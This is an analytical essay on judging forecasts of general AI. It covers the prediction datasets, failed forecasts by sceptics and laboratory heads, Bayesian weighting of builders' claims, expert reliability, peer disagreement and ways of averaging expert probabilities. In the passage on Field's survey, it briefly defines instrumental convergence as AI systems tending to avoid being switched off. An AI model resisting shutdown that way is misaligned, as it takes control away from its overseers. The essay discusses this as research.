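Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It had a column showing how each person had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. 62 predictions had that entry and 33 did not, the same numbers that the 2012 paper gave for experts and non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others had been counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread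 the column, but they had already repeated the finding in their 2014 case studies.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what people actually worked on.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Experts seem to make different predictions from other people, and experts who are trying to build general AI seem to differ from the rest of their field, though the groups are small. In AI Impacts' revised collection, the median date among predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for the 13 people trying to build general AI and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. We can't tell from the dates alone whether the builders know something others don't or chose their work because they were already hopeful.

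People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from people who answer when asked. AI Impacts compared the collection with surveys of similar groups and found that the dates in the surveys were roughly a decade later, though only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. Muehlhauser also worried about the sample because about 70% of the revised collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

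Even a perfect sample could not have included a successful prediction when Armstrong and Sotala counted, because general AI did not exist. Of the 95 predictions, 15 had failed, but a prediction of 2090 could not yet have failed, however bad the reasons for it. Half of the dates in the collection fall in 2030 or earlier, so more of them will come due in the next few years than did in the sixty years that the collection covers.

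### When the doubters were wrong

The standard example of a mistaken denial is Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". *The Times* reported the speech the next day. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about it and began to wonder whether Rutherford was right. He realized that if an atom hit by one neutron gave off two, each of those might hit another atom, and the reaction would sustain itself.

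By his own recollection long afterwards, Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction within a day of Rutherford's speech. Popular accounts treat this as a refutation, but the idea was not yet a source of power. When he applied for a patent in 1934, he did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, a little over nine years after the speech.

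Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles that mostly missed, and he was right that this would use more energy than it produced. His mistake was to conclude that no other method would work either. Someone who doubts today's language models could make the same mistake. But people remember Rutherford's denial because it was wrong. They don't tell similar stories about the physicists who dismissed schemes that never worked, though there must have been many more of them.

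In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues found his reasons as impressive as his conclusion, because he understood how much trouble the programs of his day would have with ambiguity and context. But he also suggested, wrongly, that digital computers might be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues noted in 2014 that such computers had since beaten everyone at chess and could translate most passages well enough to be understood.

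Few people in 1965 had good reason to listen to Dreyfus, who had no background in computing and was contradicting people who did. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues advise that when only a small minority of experts holds a view, one can most likely reject it as a fringe group's error. Their account of Dreyfus makes that rule hard to apply with much confidence. He was an outsider rather than a dissenting expert, but a planner who judged views by the number and credentials of their supporters would have dismissed him too, and missed the best criticism available at the time.

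Skeptics' forecasts can be wrong, as enthusiasts' can. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's predictions of endless acceleration, argued that growth usually levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve of this kind to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72%, though he presented the figure as a rough illustration. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that American use has reached about 92% and is still rising. They also cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

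In AI, the clearest cases of forecasters underestimating progress involve specific tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of hard school-competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025. The best score had reached 50.3% by June 2022. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. An AI achieved a gold-medal score in July 2025.

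In 2026 the institute reported that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, suggested that the median expert on its newer panel was underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move that expert's forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, but a weaker reason to move the panel's date for general AI by the same amount, because a system can pass the tests earlier than expected and still lack some ability that nobody thought to test.

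### The mixed record since 2022

The people building AI have done badly with their boldest short-term predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had come due by early September 2026, and the website's editors marked one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were by heads of AI laboratories. Elon Musk of xAI predicted an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

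The fourth failed prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

One in five is a poor score, but it does not measure how reliable builders are in general, because the editors choose the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Only Musk's was close to a prediction of general AI. Altman had written that agents "may" join the workforce, so it is hard to show that he was wrong. The number of radiologists shows that Hinton gave bad career advice, but not whether software reads scans better than they do.

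The one success was the Olympiad gold medal, on which Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Winning the bet does not show that Yudkowsky expected the medal, because a person who thinks an event unlikely can still bet on it if the other side thinks it even less likely. Still, together with Yudkowsky's target of 2010, the bet shows that someone can be badly wrong about general AI and later be closer than most experts on a narrower question.

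*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it describes expected developments month by month. Its forecasters compared the scenario with what happened in 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to "more like 75%". If that pace held, a milestone the scenario put 24 months away would take about 37 months at 65% or 32 at 75%. A critic could fairly call the scenario too fast, but a planner who had expected almost no change in 2025 would have been much further off.

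*AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, and earlier experience suggests some caution about self-assessment. Armstrong and colleagues divided Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers made 531 assessments and rated 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues thought impressive for such specific claims. An assessment that Kurzweil himself commissioned had given him 102 out of 108. The self-assessment of *AI 2027* at least reported that the forecast had been too fast, an error that a wish to look good would not lead people to report.

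In 2026, the median dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, also moved later, even though systems passed benchmarks faster than forecasters had expected. The forecasters may have decided that the benchmarks meant less than they once thought. But the median can also move later without anyone changing their mind. If forecasters give general AI the same chance of arriving in each year that begins without it, then every year that passes without it moves the median one year later, and only a faster shift would show that they had become more sceptical.

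### Why a denial usually looks right

Suppose that general AI arrives in the seventieth year of a field, and that at the start of every year a cautious expert announces that it won't arrive within ten years. The first sixty announcements are correct and the last ten are wrong, so the expert is right 86% of the time but wrong in the ten years when people most need to prepare. An enthusiast who announces every year that general AI will arrive within ten years is wrong for the first sixty years and right for the last ten.

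Replacing yes and no with probabilities helps a little. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Over the seventy announcements, four forecasters would score as follows.

| Probability given each year to arrival within ten years | Brier score |
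|---|---|
| 100% every year | 0.857 |
| 0% every year | 0.143 |
| 10% every year | 0.124 |
| 5% for sixty years, then 50% for ten | 0.038 |

Someone who says 10% every year scores barely better than someone who says it can't happen, although the 10% forecast would have given a planner a reason to act. The fourth forecaster scores far better than either because they became worried at the right time. A good score for someone who never changes their forecast is therefore little evidence that they would notice a change in the situation.

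The cautious expert's record is even less informative while events are still unfolding. An announcement made in year 61 covers the years through year 70, so it can't fail before then. At the end of year 69, the expert's first sixty announcements have come due, and all were correct. Another nine are still open, and all of them are about to fail. Anyone who checked the record that day would find it perfect, as they would have in year 30.

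The seventy announcements are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because each mostly repeats the one before. Counting one announcement per decade leaves six correct denials and one mistake. The same correction applies to the enthusiast's sixty failures, which repeat one mistaken judgement.

Counting how many past predictions came true can still expose a forecaster who has said for forty years that success is twenty years away, and it gives planners reason to discount a confident date from anyone who has already offered several. It works best on questions that are settled often, such as next year's test scores, where the doubters have recently done worse than the builders' poor reputation as forecasters would suggest. The builders' failed predictions of general AI show that they have been overconfident, but not how far away it is, because the list of failures would look the same a year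 before it arrived.

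## What a builder's forecast is worth as evidence

A builder's forecast is a prediction about general AI from someone who works on, leads or funds a project that aims to produce it. If a builder predicts that general AI is near, how strongly that should count as evidence for an outsider depends on how often builders make this prediction when general AI is near and how often they make it when it is not.

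Suppose a funder gives general AI a 2% chance of arriving within five years, and the head of a project then announces that it will. She thinks he would say this half the time if general AI were that close, and a tenth of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 situations like hers, general AI would be near in 20, and she would hear the announcement in 10 of those. She would also hear it in 98 of the 980 where general AI was not near. So 10 of the 108 announcements would be right, and her probability should rise from 2% to about 9%.

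When the head of the project makes the announcement, only the ratio between the two rates matters, so 5% and 1% would give the same answer as 50% and 10%. If he makes it every year, however the work is going, both rates are 100% and her probability stays at 2%. If the rates are 50% and 10%, his silence is also evidence, and it should lower her estimate to about 1.1%.

These rates are invented. The premature claims of the past seventy years give some idea of how often builders predict success when it isn't near, but nobody has observed how often they predict it when it is near. A funder who doubts that five is the right ratio can try others. A ratio of two would raise her estimate from 2% to 4%, and a ratio of ten would raise it to 17%.

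### Why the existence of a claimant means so little

A reader commenting on *Cultivating Cassandras*, a Penn Gazette article about neglected warnings, observed that he could start a blog for every major city and forecast a severe economic downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities, but that would not show exceptional skill.

The same problem arises when many projects are trying to build general AI. If there are 50 projects, and each has a 5% chance of having a leader who wrongly believes that success is near, the chance that at least one has such a leader is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Since someone will almost certainly claim that success is near even if general AI is far away, hearing the claim can raise the funder's estimate from 2% to 2.2% at most.

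A planner can learn more from a researcher's change of mind. Suppose a respected researcher has said for years that general AI is not close. The chance that he changes his mind in a given year might be 1% if he is right and 10% if he is wrong. His change of mind would raise her probability that general AI is close from 2% to 17%, although he has only joined a view that others already held. But she would have to be following him before he changed his mind. In a field of thousands, a few people will change their minds this way every year for poor reasons, and newspapers are more likely to report them than the people who quietly move their forecasts to later dates.

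A specific finding can also be strong evidence, even when it comes from someone who has always been optimistic. If he reports that an unreleased system has done two months of an engineer's work without help, the funder can ask to see the work and consider how likely such a result would be if general AI were still far away.

### What builders know and what they stand to gain

Builders' private information has become more valuable since 2001. The Singularity Institute had no results of its own when it set its early targets. By 2026 the largest laboratories could test models before anyone else saw them. They also knew which of their experiments had failed, and companies seldom publish failures. This gives them an advantage in predicting the next year or so. It helps less with predictions for the 2030s, because outsiders soon see the released models too, and nobody can test the later systems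 yet.

Being close to a project can also make a forecast worse. Armstrong and colleagues note that project managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. They also distinguish "grind", problems that yield to hard work and resources, from problems that need a new insight. People can often predict how long grind will take, but the timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century and still can't say when someone will prove it.

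A builder who thinks general AI requires only more work, and no further insight, can estimate its arrival date from the chips and power stations he expects to have. Even if his arithmetic is excellent, the date also depends on that belief, which most researchers dispute. An outsider could reasonably accept his estimate of how much computing power he will have in 2029 but reject his estimate of what AI will be able to do with it.

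Fundraising weakens the evidence even if everyone is honest. Suppose that when a company needs money, its head would predict early success 60% of the time if general AI were near and 40% of the time if it weren't. The prediction is then only 1.5 times as likely if general AI is near, so it raises the funder's probability from 2% to 3%. Investors are more likely to back the most confident founders, so the people running these companies tend to be sincere optimists. Status has a similar effect, since a person who leads one of the last steps towards general AI is more important than one who leads an ordinary software firm.

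The head of a laboratory may also have less technical knowledge than his position suggests. Armstrong and colleagues warn that chief executives, like prominent journalists and physicists, will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however distinguished they are in their own work. They suggest imagining that a non-expert's prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, so that admiration for the speaker doesn't affect how we judge it. This is good advice when the speaker offers an argument, but his identity matters when he has seen results that nobody else has.

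Who joins a project also affects how many of its staff expect general AI soon. Suppose 50 of a field's 1,000 researchers expect it soon. A new project hires 40 people, 30 of them from those 50, because believers are keener to apply. Three quarters of the project's staff now expect general AI soon, compared with 5% of the field, though nobody has learned anything from working there. If some of the doubters get bored and leave, the share rises further.

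A funder could partly correct for self-selection by asking employees what they expected when they joined. If people who arrived as doubters now expect general AI sooner, that is some evidence that the work looks promising from inside, though they may also have picked up their colleagues' opinions.

### When experts are worth trusting

Whether experts deserve trust depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that earlier researchers had been right both when they found experts biased and when they found them highly skilled. His review found real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

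Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent his career showing how experts' intuitions fail and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions often succeed. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular patterns that give useful clues about what will happen, and enough practice, with good feedback, for the expert to learn those patterns.

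Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Babies with infections show early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen.

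Many professionals are skilled at one part of their job and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Builders and their academic critics both seem to have this kind of uneven skill.

| Judgement | Are there regular patterns to learn? | Does the expert get repeated feedback? |
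|---|---|---|
| A builder predicts the next model's score on a familiar test | Often | Yes, with each new model |
| An academic critic predicts which tasks a released system will fail | Often | Yes, when someone tries them |
| A builder predicts when general AI will arrive | Nobody knows | None from an actual arrival |
| An academic critic says current methods can never produce it | Nobody knows | None that could prove the critic right |

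A professor who has taught machine learning for thirty years has no more experience of general AI arriving than a laboratory head has. Armstrong and colleagues compared predictions of dates with Shanteau's list of conditions that favour good expert judgement, and found that the only one clearly met was that people expect such predictions to contain errors. Intelligence does not make up for missing feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler distinguish expertise, which comes from experience and training, from pure reasoning ability.

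Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A builder may likewise overestimate his foresight if his forecasts attract the money that pays for the progress he predicted. The comparison is imperfect, because a planner who only wants to know when general AI will arrive can still learn from a forecast that helps bring it about.

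A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide for outsiders. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their evidence is consistent, whether or not it is good. Weak but repetitive evidence can therefore make them overconfident. This could easily happen in a laboratory where everyone has seen the same demonstration, or in a university department where everyone has read the same criticism of language models.

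Asking experts how they reached a judgement may be more useful than asking for the judgement. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of how each clinician used the scores. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they were based on, because people apply their own rules inconsistently. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that AI experts design a simple model and use its output as the forecast. A builder could state which abilities are missing, how fast each is improving and what result would make him change his predicted date, and a critic could name the first task that would change her mind if a machine did it.

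### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People tend to believe a claim more when it harms the person making it. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about its dangers. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton had no product to sell, and he had changed his mind, so his statement deserved more weight than another prediction from a lifelong enthusiast. But he was 75 and already famous, so he gave up less by leaving his job than a young engineer would have. He had also been wrong about how soon software would replace radiologists. A planner who had taken account of his departure in 2023 had no reason to count it again in 2026.

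In July 2026, employees of AI companies set out their concerns in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who publicly asks for restraint may annoy her managers and, if the request succeeds, reduce the value of her shares. But if the signatories have seen the same internal results, their signatures are not independent pieces of evidence. In a large company, a few people will sign almost anything, so the proportion who sign matters more than the number. A signatory may also want the industry to slow down because she thinks general AI would be very dangerous in 2040, without expecting it in 2028.

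When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep such shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about when general AI would arrive, because people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs before. He also said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, which is a judgement about its conduct, not about timing.

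Sceptics reply that a warning can also advertise a product, because a company that calls its next system a possible danger to humanity is telling investors that the system will be extremely powerful. The company may also welcome regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This objection is strong when a company issues a warning and then sells the system as planned. It is much less convincing when the company delays a profitable release, or when the person giving the warning no longer owns shares. A former employee may still gain readers, donations or a job at a safety organisation, so it helps to ask what the speaker would lose if everyone believed the warning and acted on it.

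Denials that general AI is near can also go against the speaker's interest. If the head of a laboratory moves his forecast to a later date while he is raising money, or one of its leading researchers says that current methods won't be enough, a planner should give that more weight than the same statement from a professor whose method competes with the laboratory's for grants.

### How well the doubters know the arguments

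The majority's opinion needs the same scrutiny as the builders'. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their views on risk and their knowledge of safety research. He defined general AI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. While 42% of respondents agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about", 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some must have agreed with both.

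Many respondents to Field's survey knew little about the arguments for concern. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but his results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. The survey also covered "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

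Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey supports this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety. Around 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

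Field also asked participants to read a short passage, which for most of them warned about AI or other new technologies. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to show that the reading had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism, though the result doesn't support that theory. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to respond.

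The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the others. A planner who discounts sceptics for not knowing the safety literature should therefore also check whether worried people know how current systems work. In any case, knowing about instrumental convergence doesn't help anyone much in judging whether general AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

### How to recognise a neglected warner

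In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy (2017), who had both worked on the White House's National Security Council, tried to find a general method for recognising people who are right about a coming disaster but are being ignored. They called such people Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They studied seven past cases, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and looked for features that recurred among the warners and among their audiences.

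The resulting list has 24 factors in four groups, covering the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. Garber (2017), in the book review *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy offer no formula and want an analyst to weigh the factors by judgement. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke said that a Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data and has typically never predicted a disaster before. He also asks whether the critics find fault with the data or simply reject the warning. At an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong.

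Some of these criteria are sensible, and the preference for people who have never predicted a disaster before fits the calculation for the new convert. But it would also exclude someone who correctly identified a slow-moving danger in 2001 and has repeated the warning ever since. Repeating a warning adds no evidence, but it doesn't weaken the original argument. Other factors on the list, such as an off-putting personality, help explain why people ignore a warning but have little to do with whether it is correct. These factors apply better to the small projects of 2001 than to the heads of the largest laboratories in 2026, who have many listeners.

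The larger problem is that all seven past cases involved warnings that came true. Clarke and Eddy acknowledge that there are many false alarms, but they did not compare the two groups to develop their criteria. Suppose that 90% of the warners who proved right were experts with data, but so were 80% of those who proved wrong. Learning that a warner was an expert with data would then raise the probability that the warning was right from 2% to only 2.2%. Finding the actual figure in place of that 80% would require studying people who warned of disasters that never happened.

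Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) discusses warnings in finance, where the reviewer makes a living by judging companies. Clarke and Eddy's book praises an analyst who predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. But thousands of similarly competent people warn about companies, and the reviewer ignores most of them because the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. When the reviewer applied the book's 24 factors to the Madoff case, the warner scored high, the decision-makers moderately, and the warning and the critics low. The method would have given the case fairly low priority, even though Clarke and Eddy had derived the method partly from it. The reviewer expected them to disagree with some of the scores.

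Clarke and Eddy then applied their method to AI, with Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra. They wrote that nearly every AI expert expected an "intelligence explosion" within seventy years. Bayesian Investor replied in a review that fewer than half did, and that the book may have confused an intelligence explosion with human-level AI. If the reviewer is right, Clarke and Eddy made a minority view look like a consensus.

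Clarke's invitation to "prove me wrong" is the most useful of the criteria for judging a builder in 2026, because a laboratory can choose to meet it. The laboratory can let independent researchers examine the unreleased results that make its leaders confident, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. If it doesn't, a planner must estimate how often those leaders would sound just as confident without the results.

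## Combining majority and minority into one probability

Suppose a planner asks ten experts how likely general AI is to arrive within ten years. Nine say 1%. The tenth, who works at a large laboratory, says 50%. The planner has no strong reason to think any of them more reliable than the others, but she needs a single probability on which to base her budget. Depending on how she combines the answers, she could defend 1%, 6% or 25%.

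The choice depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what a person should believe when someone equally well informed disagrees, a question philosophers have argued about since the early 2000s.

### When equally good judges disagree

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends who work out in their heads what each diner owes at a restaurant. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired tonight. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He gives similar advice for two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

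The first friend can't dismiss the second by saying that $45 is wrong, because that is what they disagree about. In a talk covered by the Swarthmore Phoenix article *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation* (2007), Christensen said that people should not rely on their own reasoning about the disputed question when judging who is more likely to have made the mistake.

Elga defends the "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). If I thought beforehand that a friend and I were equally likely to be wrong whenever we disagreed, I should still think so after we disagree. Suppose instead that two people disagree about 100 horse races, and the first is 70% confident each time that he is right. He would conclude that he had been right about 70 times and was much the better judge, without learning who won any of the races. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if the man really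 is the better judge.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this rule ignores the evidence the two people were judging. He imagines two people who misread evidence that supports a probability of 0.3, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable probability for them to hold, but Kelly doubts that two people can make a bad judgement reasonable just by sharing their estimates.

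Kelly thinks that even someone who reasoned well should take other people's opinions into account. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less sure of it if every colleague who checks it independently says that it fails, because their opinions are evidence even though they are wrong. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends both on the original evidence and on what other people concluded from it, and no general rule fixes how much each counts. He replies to Elga that how confident someone should be depends on what the evidence supports in each case, and that he never recommended being 70% confident in every disagreement.

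Kelly and Elga disagree about whether good reasoning can justify someone in giving his own view more weight when he has no independent way to show that he reasoned better. This makes no difference for many planners, because Kelly agrees that people who know only the opinions of equally able judges should weigh those opinions equally. A ministry official who can't follow the technical arguments is nearly in that position, so both philosophers would tell her to count the laboratory's expert as one in ten. If she can follow the arguments, Kelly would let her give more weight to whoever made the better case, while Elga would want a reason independent of her own verdict.

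Elga's rule also requires little compromise between people who disagree about many related questions. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about most of these related questions, so she considers Beth less likely than herself to be right about abortion, and the rule doesn't require her to give Beth's view equal weight. Builders and their critics are often in the same situation. Someone who expects general AI by 2030 usually also disagrees with the sceptics about what test scores mean, whether language models reason and how much a new idea would matter. Each side can follow Elga's rule and barely change its estimate. A planner who holds no view on any of these questions can't use this reason to give either side less weight.

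### Why ten opinions may be fewer than ten

A large majority can be very strong evidence. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Elga accepts that when 99 equals have assessed a question independently, their answers should far outweigh one's own.

The calculation depends on how independently the forecasters reached their opinions. As Kelly writes, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it, as did Harvard's leading thinker. Cohen did not believe that so many students had reached their teachers' conclusions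 by themselves. A student who adopts a good teacher's opinion may be more likely to be right than one who works alone, but his agreement is not further evidence for that opinion.

Statisticians can put a number on the loss. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A thousand provide as much as just under two, so surveying a whole profession would be hardly better than asking nine of its members.

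The planner should therefore ask her nine sceptics why they said 1%. If all nine rely on the same well-known criticism of language models, she might count them as one opinion and average 1% with the dissenter's 50%, which gives 25.5%. If they rely on three unrelated arguments, she might count them as three opinions, which gives about 13%. She should examine the dissenter's side in the same way. If she invited nine of his colleagues, who had seen the same internal results and also said 50%, the average of all 19 answers would rise from 5.9% to 26.8%, although his colleagues had given her no new evidence.

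Experts who defer to each other make this worse. If each of the nine privately thinks 5% but says 1% because colleagues do, the planner will see agreement that comes partly from deference. Readers who commented on *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommended distinguishing between the impression a person forms from the evidence and the belief they hold after taking other people's views into account. A planner who wants to combine opinions should ask experts for their impressions. She can then use these to form her own belief and act on it without counting anyone's opinion twice.

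### Whether to trust one's own reading of the arguments

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), the essay those readers were discussing, argues for something close to complete deference. In most cases, people should pay almost no attention to which view they find most persuasive and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of the experts. On this view, someone convinced by an argument that general AI will arrive in 2029 could still say so, but the probability he assigns to it should be roughly the same as the experts'.

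Yudkowsky had argued for something close to the opposite in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book published the same month. He thought experts and institutions can keep making a mistake that an outsider can see if nobody able to correct it would gain by doing so. His main example was Japanese monetary policy. He had sided with economists who said the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, although the bank employed many experts and he was not one. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and he thought the results showed its critics had been right. He also filled his home with more than a hundred bright bulbs to treat his wife's winter depression, which seemed to work, although he had found no study that had tried so much light.

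Two successes an author selects for his own book can't show how often such judgements succeed. Cranks also have explanations of why the experts are biased. Lewis adds that people who explain away the experts' opinion rarely apply the explanation to themselves. If academics misjudge general AI because they want to protect their reputations, an amateur who enjoys being ahead of the academics has a motive to misjudge it too. Evidence that the experts are unreliable would be a reason to be less certain, but not to trust the amateur.

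Yudkowsky replied to worries of this kind by recommending that people test their judgement with experiments and bets. He also warned that habitual modesty makes capable people too anxious to try things that would work. The bulbs suited this approach because they were cheap and the couple would know within weeks whether they helped. Someone who disagrees with the experts about next year's AI models can test their judgement almost as quickly. Nobody can quickly test a prediction about which decade general AI will arrive in, so Yudkowsky's method supports trusting oneself less on that question than in his own examples.

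A rule of deference may also count against itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it must become less confident in it. A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a short restatement of Lewis's essay, raised the same problem for Lewis's rule by asking what happens if the experts on knowledge think that people should not always defer to experts. They may well think so, since *More hope for conciliationism* reports a largely negative reception for the view that disagreement should greatly reduce one's confidence.

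Christensen told 3:16 AM that he was much less confident in his view than he would have been if all excellent philosophers in the field had shared it. He joked that he was probably still a little more confident than his view allowed. His answer shows that someone can hold the view despite the problem. A planner can lean towards expert opinion without being certain that she should, just as a doctor can follow a guideline she is only 80% sure of.

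Deference also requires judgment, because a planner has to decide who the experts are. Conference authors, superforecasters and people who work on AI risk have given dates that differ by well over a decade. Lewis's rule is to follow the experts' consensus, but the planner can't choose among these groups without some opinion about which kinds of knowledge help predict general AI.

### Three ways to average ten experts

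A planner who has chosen her experts still needs a rule for combining their answers. A simple vote is inadequate. Kelly considers three equals, two of whom believe in God and one of whom doesn't. If they all suspended judgement, the dissenter would count for as much as the other two together, and if they all adopted the majority's belief, he would count for nothing. Probabilities allow a compromise. If one person gives 0.5 and another gives 0.1, both can move to 0.3.

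That compromise is the arithmetic mean, which for the panel of ten is (9 × 1% + 50%) / 10 = 5.9%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Both are 1%, so the median is 1%.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. The planner first turns each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 1% becomes odds of 1/99, and 50% becomes odds of 1. She then multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

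((1/99)⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 0.016

Finally she turns this back into a probability, 0.016 / 1.016, or about 1.6%.

The three rules also respond differently as more experts join the dissenter.

| Experts who say 50% (the rest say 1%) | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 5.9% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 15.7% | 1% | 3.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 6 of 10 | 30.4% | 50% | 13.7% |

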